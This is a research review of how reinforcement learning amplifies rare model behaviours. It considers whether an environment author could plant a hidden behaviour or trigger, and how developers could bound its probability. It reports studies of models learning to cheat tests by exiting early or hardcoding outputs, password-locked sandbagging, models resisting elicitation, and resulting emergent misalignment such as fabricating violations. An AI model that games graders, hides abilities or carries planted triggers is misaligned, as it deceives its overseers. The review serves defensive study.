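If training only sharpens the model's existing distribution, a better way of sampling from the starting model should give similar accuracy. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which aims to draw each answer in proportion to the fourth power of its probability under the model. The method takes a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version, depending mainly on the probability the model assigns to each full version. It uses no reward and changes no weights.

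The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. GRPO trained only on mathematics.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
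| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, GRPO added 29 points to the first model and power sampling added 25. Lowering the temperature, which favors likely tokens at each step, added 19. The Phi results are a weaker comparison because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens per answer.

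These results explain much of the gain in mathematics, where a model's most probable answers are often correct. They have little bearing on a planted behavior, because power sampling suppresses rare outputs, whereas a grader can reward a rare output and not the common ones. If one output is 200 times less likely than another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 1.6 billion times less likely.

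### Why trained models lose rare answers

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the losses at large k to problems that the starting model solves too rarely for a group of rollouts to reliably include a correct answer. Groups without one provide no signal to preserve correct answers, while updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights. The exact solution with a drift penalty does not explain these losses.

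Zhou's remedy sharpens the model on problems where the starting model gives enough correct answers and holds it close to its start on the rest. In runs with three random seeds, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage compared with GRPO. Yue and colleagues tested a uniform drift penalty, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large k.

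The same process could work against an environment author, because training on other tasks may make the behavior the author wants to teach rarer before it is ever rewarded.

### Evidence that training can expand ability

*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks, describes models that answer questions by searching large document collections. The starting model was the publicly available GLM 4.5 Air. The developers trained one version for three rounds on writing biomedical reports and measured max@k, the best score among k attempts. After training, a single attempt matched the starting model's best of eight, and the better of two attempts beat its best of sixteen. Max@k was higher after training at every k they tested.

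The grader gives partial credit for each required fact in a report, so a higher average can come from fuller reports on questions that both models partly answer. The averages therefore do not establish the developers' conclusion that the trained model solves problems in two attempts that the starting model cannot solve in sixteen.

Another version was trained to find a single person or thing from many clues. Before training, the developers removed the questions that the starting model had failed in all sixteen attempts. After one round of training, the model solved 37.2 percent of these questions at least once in sixteen attempts. Training never rewarded attempts at these questions, so any real improvement must have carried over from other questions through the shared weights.

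However, sixteen failures cannot show that a skill was absent. A starting model that answers a question correctly 2 percent of the time has a 72 percent chance of failing sixteen times in a row. Without any training, it has a 28 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another sixteen attempts. Giving the untrained model a second set of attempts would show how much of the 37.2 percent is due to chance. Yang's data suggest how large this effect is. The trained models solved 14 percent of the problems that their starting models had failed eight times, and the starting models solved 11 percent of those that the trained models had failed eight times.

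Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *AuXSpec* because they used far more attempts. Their models turn the description of a programming problem into a formal specification, a precise statement of what a correct program must do, written in the proof language Lean. They trained the models with supervised fine-tuning on about 19,500 examples, then with reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems, the fine-tuned model solved 85.7 percent before reinforcement learning and 96.3 percent after it. It solved 33 problems only after reinforcement learning and one only before it. Yue and colleagues found the reverse with the same number of attempts.

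The 300 problems were not in the training data, so this improvement must also have carried over from other problems. Part of it may come from learning to satisfy the grader, since Wang and colleagues use the same acceptance criteria for training and testing, including approval by language-model judges. The result also doesn't show that the earlier model was incapable of producing the 33 solutions. If it solved a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it would still fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time. But the result does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce coverage at large k.

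Another argument for expansion concerns the length of training. ProRL (2025) reports that its recipe for prolonged training enlarges the set of problems a model can solve. According to Verma, who did not test the recipe, it combines more steps with a broad mix of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model, the fixed copy that the drift penalty measures distance from. After each reset, the penalty starts again from the current model, so in theory the odds of a behavior can grow by another factor of exp(R/b).

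Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2. On physics, at the token limit used in training, the whole gain came from finishing more answers. Yang also counted clear wins, which are problems where one model succeeded in at least half of its eight attempts and the other finished all eight and got them wrong. ProRL v2 had three clear wins and its starting model had none. By a looser count, which includes problems where the starting model ran out of tokens in some attempts, ProRL v2's reach was 6.7 points. Across all the recipes, the number of training steps correlated only weakly (0.13) with clear wins. Eight attempts per problem are too few to determine what ProRL does at large k.

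Long runs can also look like expansion when they amplify very rare successes. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues drew about 230 rollouts per training problem. If a problem has a success rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is about 2 percent in 230 rollouts and 63 percent in 10,000. A pass@256 test would nearly always class this problem as unsolvable for the starting model, so if a long run found and strengthened the rare success, the ability would seem new.

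For an environment author, it makes little difference whether a behavior was absent or merely very rare, as long as training makes it common.

### Testing whether a harmful behavior is available

A developer can sample the starting model on an environment's tasks and look for a harmful behavior. If the behavior appears, reward can strengthen it. If it doesn't, the test still gives an upper limit on its probability p. Setting the chance of n misses in a row, (1 − p)^n, to 5 percent and solving for p gives

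p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So with 95 percent confidence, the rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean samples leave room for a rate of 0.3 percent.

Training draws many more samples than that. A run of 1,000 steps, with 256 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, draws

1,000 × 256 × 8 = 2,048,000 rollouts

A behavior with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear about 20 times in this run if every task allowed and rewarded it. If only 2 percent of the tasks did, about 41,000 rollouts could produce a rewarded instance, with 0.4 successes on average and a 34 percent chance of at least one. These figures assume that the probability stays constant until the first success.

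The next table combines the two calculations for an author who supplies 2 percent of the tasks.

| Clean samples from the starting model | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Average successes at that rate in 41,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 7,000 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 480 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 12 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.2 |

After n clean samples, N training rollouts could still produce up to about 3N/n successes. To reduce this figure to one, the developer needs three times as many clean samples as training will draw from the author's tasks, or about 123,000 samples for 41,000 rollouts. This is possible for short tasks but expensive for long ones that use tools.

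The bound applies only to the mix of prompts in the test, so clean results on ordinary coding tasks provide no bound for an environment whose files contain a hint. The bound also depends on the token limit, because a short limit can cut off a rollout before the behavior would appear.

Recognizing the behavior is harder than checking a mathematical answer. If the developer's detector catches only half of the instances, the limit doubles to 6/n. A developer who doesn't know what to look for has no detector. The environment's grader is a poor substitute because its author may have written it to reward the hidden behavior together with ordinary success.

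A pass@k comparison can also miss a planted trigger if the test prompts don't contain it. In the earlier example, a coding model learns to recommend a vendor's library whenever a certain phrase appears. If the rate without the phrase is 5 percent before and after training, the chance of at least one recommendation in 64 attempts is 96 percent for both models, so the comparison shows no change.

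## Experiments that set the starting probability by hand

When researchers compare a released model with its starting model, they can only estimate how likely a behavior was before training. A controlled experiment avoids this by varying the starting probability and then applying the same reward to every version of the model. Clay and colleagues did this with a film quote and one competition math problem.

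### A sentence made more or less likely

The target sentence is a 68-character line about life and a box of chocolates. Clay and colleagues prepared three versions of each of four Qwen models:

- a raised version, fine-tuned on film quotes, of which 20 percent were the target and 80 percent were other lines
- the unmodified model
- a suppressed version, trained away from the target until it no longer appeared in 10,000 samples

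They then trained every version with a sparse reward. An output that contained the whole sentence earned between 0.5 and 1, with deductions for extra text, and any other output earned 0. The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the sentence before and after this training.

| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
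| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

The unmodified models differ in size and generation as well as in starting probability, so comparisons within a row are more informative. The smallest model learned the sentence almost perfectly when its starting probability was 8 percent and hardly at all when it was 0.31 percent. The largest unmodified model never produced the sentence and learned nothing, despite its size.

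Clay and colleagues write that the unmodified 1.7-billion-parameter model "failed entirely" with sparse reward, but their table shows the behavior's rate rising twentyfold, from 0.48 to 10.0 percent. In the toy model from the theory section, that rise takes about 94 percent of the time needed to reach 50 percent, so a longer run might have succeeded. However, Clay and colleagues also describe the reward curve for this run as flat at zero, which does not fit a final rate of 10 percent.

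The 7-billion-parameter model's reward stayed flat for about 40 training steps before it rose. If the two models were otherwise alike, the same toy calculation would give a wait of roughly 250 steps for a starting probability of 0.48 percent. So for starting probabilities well above zero, the sparse-reward results seem to reflect differences in waiting time more than a fixed threshold.

### One competition problem with partial credit

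The mathematics experiment used a single problem from the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students. It asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y, each between −100 and 100, that satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. The pair (0, 0) is in both lists, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

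With sparse reward, only the answer 117 earned anything. For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter language model read each attempt and gave credit for five steps:

| Step | Credit |
|---|---|
| Start a correct method, such as factoring | 0.05 |
| Find the relations between x and y | 0.05 |
| Apply the limits of −100 and 100 correctly | 0.10 |
| Count the solutions for at least one case | 0.15 |
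| Notice that (0, 0) counts twice and subtract it | 0.25 |

An attempt with all five steps but a wrong final answer earned 0.6. The answer 118, which a solver gets by forgetting the last subtraction, also earned 0.6, and the correct answer, 117, earned 1. The credit grew with each step to reward the model for continuing instead of stopping after the easy steps. The grader also deducted 0.3 if the model repeated itself and 0.5 if it left out the required answer format.

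Clay and colleagues again prepared raised and suppressed versions, this time of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of 128 attempts that reached 117.

| Training | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6 | 3.92 | 0.00 |
| After sparse reward | 85.9 | 10.2 | 0.00 |
| After dense reward | 86.7 | 92.2 | 0.00 |

With sparse reward, the unmodified model's correct attempts rose from 5 to 13, which could just barely be chance. The rise to 92.2 percent with dense reward is too large to be chance.

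The suppressed model's average dense reward climbed steadily to about 0.6, the most an attempt could earn without the right answer. The model had relearned how to get nearly all of the partial credit, but none of its 128 attempts gave the right answer, 117. The remaining 0.4 was available only for that answer, which the earlier training had suppressed, so the reward for this last step was as sparse as before. A rising reward curve therefore does not show that the target behavior has appeared, even when the grader was designed to lead the model to it.

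### How low a start dense reward can overcome

Clay and colleagues claim that dense reward works even with negligible support in the starting model, and they present this as going beyond pass@k. But their successes began at rates that a pass@k test would easily detect. A model that solves a problem in 3.92 percent of attempts has a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a model that solves it in 0.48 percent of attempts has a 99.3 percent chance of doing so in 1,024. Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 times, so both behaviors were already available by their standard.

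The sentence experiment includes lower starting probabilities. Its dense reward was 1 minus the normalized edit distance to the target, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.

| Unmodified model | Start | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
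| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Dense reward helped most where sparse reward had started to work but was slow. It never produced the sentence in a model that had not produced it before, and all four suppressed models also stayed at zero. These models are the cases closest to "negligible support".

Although edit distance gives some credit to almost any text, it failed here, probably because small gains do not lead toward the sentence. A model can raise its score by writing a text of about the right length with the right common letters, and a half-correct string is less natural English than an ordinary sentence on another subject. Dense reward also gives 67/68, or 0.985, to a version with one wrong letter, which earns nothing with sparse reward. Clay and colleagues suspect that this credit for near misses is why the raised 1.7-billion-parameter model reproduced the exact sentence less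 often after dense reward than after sparse reward.

In both experiments, the grader contained the target. One grader measured the output's distance from an exact sentence, and the other listed the steps, the correct answer and the most common wrong answer for a single problem. To plant a behavior this way, an environment author would have to know the intermediate steps in advance and write them into the grader, where a developer could read them.

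Some methods derive partial credit without anyone writing the steps down, but they work poorly when success is rare. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested VinePPO, among other methods, on a puzzle in which ten paths of ten points each lead out from a center, and the model must give the path to a named endpoint. VinePPO values each step of an attempt by how often further attempts from that point succeed. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in the test never solved the puzzle, so every step had the same value and the method gave no training signal.

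Prakash and Buvanesh then estimated the value of each step with stronger helper models, which solved about 65 and 85 percent of the puzzles. This gave a signal for roughly half the steps, but the trained model still failed and often filled its output with repeated characters. A method that rewards variety among attempts also failed. All the methods worked on an easier version of the puzzle that the starting model solved about 20 percent of the time. Adding easier puzzles to the training mix did work on the hard version.

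### Similar starting rates with different outcomes

Starting probability alone cannot explain the difference between the results of Clay and colleagues' two experiments. With sparse reward, the frequency of the sentence rose from 3.52 to 99.9 percent, while the frequency of correct solutions to the competition problem rose from 3.92 to only 10.2 percent. Clay and colleagues attribute the second result to correct solutions being too rare to sample, but these were initially slightly more common than the sentence.

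Because the models and tasks differ, several explanations are possible. One is that every success on the sentence contains the same tokens, so each update pushes the model in the same direction. Correct solutions to the problem vary in wording and share most of their text with attempts that go wrong near the end. An update from one correct solution may therefore do little to make another more likely.

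Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found a similar gap between versions of one model. They took published copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining and trained them on newly generated arithmetic problems. Two copies started at 3.5 percent accuracy. With the same reward for correct answers, the best run reached 8.5 percent from one and 55 percent from the other. A copy from the end of the main pretraining stage started lower, at 2.5 percent, and gained 79.5 percentage points on average.

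This is consistent with the link between coverage and learning, because Mao and colleagues measured accuracy using only the model's most likely answer to each problem. A model can get a problem wrong in this test and still sample the right answer one time in ten. The copies that learned well may have had better coverage than their accuracy suggested. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what reward could strengthen.

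Results also varied considerably between repeated runs. The four runs behind the average gain of 79.5 points finished between 61.5 and 90.5 percent. Clay and colleagues' tables give only one figure per condition, so small differences between conditions deserve little weight.

### What random rewards strengthen

If reward mainly amplifies what a model already does, some amplification might occur even when the reward contains no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 percent, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

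Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training with random rewards, the model wrote Python code in its reasoning in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9 percent of those answers and in 28.0 percent of the others. After training, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6 percent. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would account for about 10 points of the 21.4-point gain.

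Shao and colleagues also trained the habit directly by rewarding any answer that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99 percent of answers contained code. Four of the other models they studied had never written code before training, and none of the rewards for mathematics changed how they reasoned much. Random rewards also seldom helped models outside the Qwen family, and made some of them worse.

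Random rewards have a consistent effect even though advantages in GRPO average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's cap of about 20 percent on changes in a token's probability. If a token has a probability of 0.9, an upward push never reaches the cap, since a 20 percent increase would take the probability above 1, but a downward push stops at 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 is capped in both directions, at 0.012 and 0.008. Random pushes therefore favor tokens that are already likely.

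When Shao and colleagues removed the cap, the steady rise disappeared, though some runs still improved by chance. The 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues presents the cap as the explanation with more confidence than the first version did, but other researchers dispute it:

- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve test answers it memorized in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH500 problems from their first 60 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards raised the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 but did little for Llama or harmed it.
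- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the cap has too small an effect, and that stronger models gain because they give fewer wrong answers for chance to reward.

Memorized answers cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues saw gains from random rewards on their newly generated problems. The effect was unstable across twelve OLMo-2 copies from the later stage of pretraining, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. The copy with the largest gain started at 13.5 percent, and its average rose mostly because four of its eight runs reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

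In another test, Mao and colleagues trained two copies on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The answers came from the weaker copy, which started at 2.5 percent accuracy. In its best run, the stronger copy rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, while the weaker one never finished above 9.5 percent. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the models. The test also clearly shows the effect of shared weights, because training the stronger copy on the weaker one's mostly wrong answers made it more likely to answer correctly.

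The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompts. Clay and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 100 mathematics prompts and with 10,000 varied prompts from chatbot conversations. The mathematics prompts reproduced the gain, while the varied prompts brought little improvement on one mathematics test and a decline on another. In a version of OLMo 3, random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems from 86 to about 32 percent, while scores for general knowledge and following instructions fell by only two or three points. Random rewards on a broad set of prompts lowered all three scores.

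Clay and colleagues explain both narrow results by saying that repetition on a few prompts makes the model more certain of what it already tends to do, which helps only if that tendency is good.

An environment author could not use random rewards to plant a chosen behavior, because the author can't control which habit grows and the proposed mechanism favors common outputs over rare ones. A feature that is already common may spread during training even if the grader ignores it, so a developer who sees a habit grow can't conclude that a grader rewarded it.

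### Skills hidden behind a password

An older experiment set the starting probability of whole skills. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer could bring out abilities that a model has but does not show. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the skill without the password.

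In one method, the model answered 640 problems per round, a grader scored the answers, and the model trained on the best 64. After 50 rounds, or 32,000 graded answers, the method had recovered most of the hidden skill in writing programs and in explaining errors in code. It worked less well in mathematics. The locked model imitated a weak model with one billion parameters, which was so poor at mathematics that good solutions rarely appeared. When Greenblatt and colleagues instead locked a model to output random tokens, training with reward recovered none of the hidden skill.

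The locked models all had the skill, since they used it when given the password. Reward could recover it only if the model sometimes used it without the password. These experiments separate what a model can do with some prompt from what it samples on the training prompts, while pass@k comparisons tend to merge the two. Finer-grained rewards sped up recovery somewhat but did not change the overall result.

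Demonstrations were far more efficient. For tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that reward may work less well on skills hidden for other reasons. They had trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so even its poor answers contained something that reward could reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to avoid a behavior can resist attempts to restore it with reward, while supervised examples restore it quickly.

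## Experiments with prompts and demonstrations inside the environment

If a model almost never shows a behavior on a task, an environment author can add a hint, such as a partial solution in the prompt or an example in a project file. The hint might bring out a skill the model already has, as the password readily did for the password-locked models in the last section.

A hint solves only half of the problem, because later users' prompts normally won't contain it. The probability of the behavior with the hint determines whether reward has anything to strengthen, while the probability without it shows whether training has changed the model's ordinary behavior.

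### Hints that are too weak or too strong

GRPO learns from a group of rollouts only if some succeed and others fail. If a rollout with the hint succeeds with probability h, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is

1 − h^8 − (1 − h)^8

| Success rate with the hint | Chance that a group of eight provides a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 7.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

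A hint that raises the rate of the behavior from 0.5 to 50 percent gives nearly every group of eight attempts a mix of rewards to learn from. The model learns little if the hint makes the behavior almost certain, because all eight attempts usually get the same reward. After training, it shows the behavior whenever it sees the hint, as it did before training.

### Partial solutions to hard mathematics problems

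The most detailed measurements come from mathematics. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 256 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. For each problem, they took a human-written solution and looked for the shortest opening part that let the starting model succeed at least once. If no length they tried was enough, they used an opening of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution.

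Half of the training prompts included this partial solution and an instruction to study the steps and finish the work. The other half contained only the problem. The table gives success rates in percent on the hard problems without any hint.

| Training | One attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 |
| Hard problems, no hints | 13.55 | 32.89 |
| Hard problems, half with hints | 15.50 | 42.53 |
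| Hard and 256 easy problems, no hints | 8.22 | 23.81 |
| The same, with hints added | 14.32 | 38.93 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, no hints | 2.24 | 25.12 |
| The same, with hints added | 13.98 | 36.42 |

When the model trained on the hard problems alone, most of the gain came without hints, because the starting model already had a 0.57 percent success rate on them. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5 percent has a 53 percent chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, so many of the "unsolvable" problems were probably just rarely solved. Hints added about 2 points with a single attempt and nearly 10 points with 16 attempts, which is roughly 25 more problems out of 256.

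Hints made a much larger difference when easy problems made up most of the training mix. With 1,000 easy problems, single-attempt success on the hard ones reached 2.24 percent without hints and 13.98 percent with them, which was almost as high as when training included no easy problems.

Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to interference, in which updates from problems that already earn reward hold back progress on the others. In one run, the model learned a hard problem more slowly when it also trained on an unrelated easy problem than when it trained on the hard one alone. Such interference could also hold back learning of a rare behavior that an environment author wants to teach, but these results suggest that a hint can largely offset the interference.

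Changing the algorithm did not work as well as giving hints. Qu and colleagues tried a bonus for less predictable text, a looser limit on increases in probability, and a reward based on the best of several attempts. None made more of the hard problems solvable than ordinary training did, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random.

### Demonstrations that only a developer can use

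An environment can contain everything in these prompts, including versions of a task with and without a partial solution. Choosing the right length for the partial solution is harder because it requires access to the starting model or a similar one. Several related methods also require changes to the training algorithm, which the environment's author does not control.

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Guide. The model first attempts each problem without help, and it tries again with a hint only if every attempt fails. The hint, which the language model GPT-4o has written from a reference solution, suggests a general approach without giving the steps.

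Guide then changes the update itself. GRPO normally compares a token's current probability with its probability at the time of sampling, using the same prompt for both. For answers sampled with a hint, Guide uses

π(token | problem) / π_old(token | problem, hint)

where π_old is the model that wrote the answer, and both probabilities also depend on the answer's earlier tokens. The update therefore aims directly at the model's behavior without the hint. An ordinary environment cannot bring this about, because the developer's software trains on each rollout with the prompt that produced it.

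Nath and colleagues also estimate how much one small update improves the success rate p without the hint. With ordinary GRPO, the gain is proportional to p². Guide adds a term proportional to

(1 − p)^k × p

where k is the number of rollouts. If p is 0.5 percent, k is eight and the advantages are equal, the added term is about 190 times as large as the ordinary one.

The difference grows as p shrinks. If p increases at a rate of p², going from one in a million to 1 percent takes about a million units of training, while at a rate of p it takes about nine. This calculation is idealized, and the added term is still zero when p is zero. It also assumes Guide's altered update, so it can't be used to predict how much an ordinary hinted environment would change behavior without the hint.

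Guide's measured gains over ordinary GRPO were small. Across seven sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0 percent after Guide and 49.3 percent after GRPO, up from 38.4 percent before training. When the model could write longer answers, the two methods were almost equal, at 49.6 and 49.3 percent. A 32-billion-parameter model gained more from Guide, averaging 56.3 percent compared with 52.9 percent for GRPO.

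Two other methods also depend on the developer. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) first runs the model through all the tasks without hints, then reveals the first part of a reference solution for problems the model failed on every attempt. *ADHint* (2025) begins the answer with a stronger model's text and also trains on that text, which removes the barrier that loss masking normally creates.

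Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations does not always work better than placing them in the prompt. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the complete human solutions, it solved only 2.0 percent of the hard problems in a single attempt. It solved 5.1 percent after fine-tuning on the partial solutions followed by its own successful continuations, and 13.6 percent after reinforcement learning without hints. The researchers suggest that the human solutions were too unlike the model's own way of reasoning. The password-locked models recovered much of their skill from a single example, but they already had the skill it showed.

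### How quickly a model discovers a cheat

Mathematics problems reward behavior that the developer wants, but Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied unwanted behavior. They changed the tests of 103 programming problems so that correct programs failed and the model could earn reward only by cheating. It could end the program before the tests ran or write the expected outputs into the code.

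The system prompt, a text placed before the task, described both cheats with examples. Jose and Stastny then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a publicly available model from Meta, with GRPO for 24 steps of four problems each. In some runs, the model learned to cheat in nearly every attempt by the end, but in others it never learned to cheat, even with the descriptions in its prompt.

Chance may explain the difference between runs. At this batch size, each run has 96 groups of rollouts. If each group had eight rollouts and the model cheated successfully in one attempt out of 1,000, a run would have a 54 percent chance of at least one success. The group size and starting rate are assumptions, but the example shows how identical runs could end differently when training is this short.

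A second version of the model was first trained on about 56,000 documents that other language models had written in the style of articles and reports. The documents described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. With the same hints and reward, this version was cheating in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps.

The documents taught the model about the cheats and presented them favorably, and Jose and Stastny expect both to make cheating more likely. The hinted prompt already explained how to cheat, so the favorable presentation may have mattered more. Separating the two effects would require documents that describe the cheats neutrally.

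The result shows that a hint's effect depends on what the model learned earlier. The same prompt can be too weak for one starting model and strong enough for another, and an environment author normally has no control over the documents a developer uses in earlier training.

### When the behavior carries over

After training with a hint, the behavior may also appear without it. The results in *POPE* partly support this, since training with hints improved performance on problems without them. However, the training mix also included those same problems without hints, so once the model occasionally solved one, reward could strengthen that success directly. The experiment therefore does not show how much would carry over from training on hinted tasks alone.

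In one *POPE* test, the wording around a hint affected what the model carried over to problems without hints. Qu and colleagues changed the instruction so that the model had to continue the partial solution it was given as a hint without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any of it. The trained model then solved more problems with hints, but fewer without them.

They explain this by an overlap between reasoning with and without the hint. When a model goes back over the steps it has been given, it passes through points that it could also reach on its own, and what it learns there remains useful without the hint. Loss masking suggests another, compatible explanation. When the model restates a step in its answer, the restated words are part of its own output, so the update can act on them.

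Constant hints can prevent the carryover. Nath and colleagues compared different rules for when to give a hint and tested the models without hints on other problems:

| Hints during training | Average single-attempt accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never (ordinary GRPO) | 49.3% |
| Only when every attempt failed | 51.0% |
| When fewer than a quarter of attempts succeeded | 50.5% |
| Always | 41.0% |

The model that always had hints gained only 2.5 points in accuracy and finished more than 8 points below the model that never had them. Nath and colleagues conclude that too many hints keep the model from learning to reason independently. But all the hinted runs used Guide's altered update, which was unstable in some settings, so a model trained with constant hints in an ordinary environment might do better or worse.

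*Shallow Beliefs* provides a different kind of evidence because it also tested the models in situations unlike the training tasks. In one situation, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its program will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. This tests whether the model fabricates a violation. In other tests, an automated auditor talked with the model and looked for deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

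Models became more misaligned on these tests only in runs where they learned to cheat. The average misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1 and excluding one disputed test, rose from 0.265 to 0.298 in the ordinary model and from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model that had trained on the documents. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

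So training with a hint affected behavior unrelated to the hint. However, Jose and Stastny measured cheating itself only during training, when the prompt always described the cheats, so it is not known whether the models would cheat on programming tasks without that prompt.

In another experiment, the two researchers influenced which other behavior the model picked up alongside cheating. They first trained the starting model on about 19,000 documents containing the claim that models that cheat also judge ethical questions by consequences. After reinforcement learning on the same programming tasks, this model gave consequence-based reasons much more often. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had a comparable effect alone.

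Rewarding one behavior can therefore strengthen another that the model has learned to associate with it. An environment author could use this to instill a goal that applies beyond the training tasks. But the starting model must already have the association, and in this experiment it came from supervised training on documents, which an environment author does not control.

### When an open request weakens the behavior

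Prompting a model for a behavior during training can make it less likely to show that behavior later, when the prompt is absent. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *Inoculation Prompting* to keep unwanted traits out of fine-tuned models. In their simplest example, they trained a model on answers to math questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learns both habits. If every training example starts with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answers in English once the instruction is removed, but still often uses capitals.

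In a related test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French. Without any added instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time. When they added the instruction to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. A model that already predicts Spanish after such an instruction needs little adjustment to fit a Spanish answer, so there is less pressure to change its general behavior. The instruction's meaning also matters. On a dataset of insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that only said the model writes code did not.

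The protection covers only what the prompt describes. When Tan and colleagues trained models on three narrow datasets with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models learned much less broad misalignment. But they still showed the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, without the prompt.

The method also weakened a planted trigger. Half of 12,000 fine-tuning examples contained a special string and insecure code, and the other half contained neither. A prompt warning that the model behaves badly when it sees an unusual token greatly reduced the trigger's later effect. The prompt didn't name the string, so a developer could use this method without knowing the trigger. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger gave much less protection.

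Jose and Stastny found that inoculation prompting also works with reinforcement learning. They added to the hints either a statement that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script or a request to cheat whenever possible to help the developers test their environments. The models learned to cheat but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to.

The documents that presented cheating as acceptable did not have this effect. Models trained on them spoke favorably of cheating, even when another model argued against it, but became more misaligned once they learned to cheat. Their runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the full set of tests, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs that started from the ordinary model without an inoculation prompt. Permission to cheat in the training prompt therefore had a different effect from an earlier acquired belief that cheating was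 acceptable.

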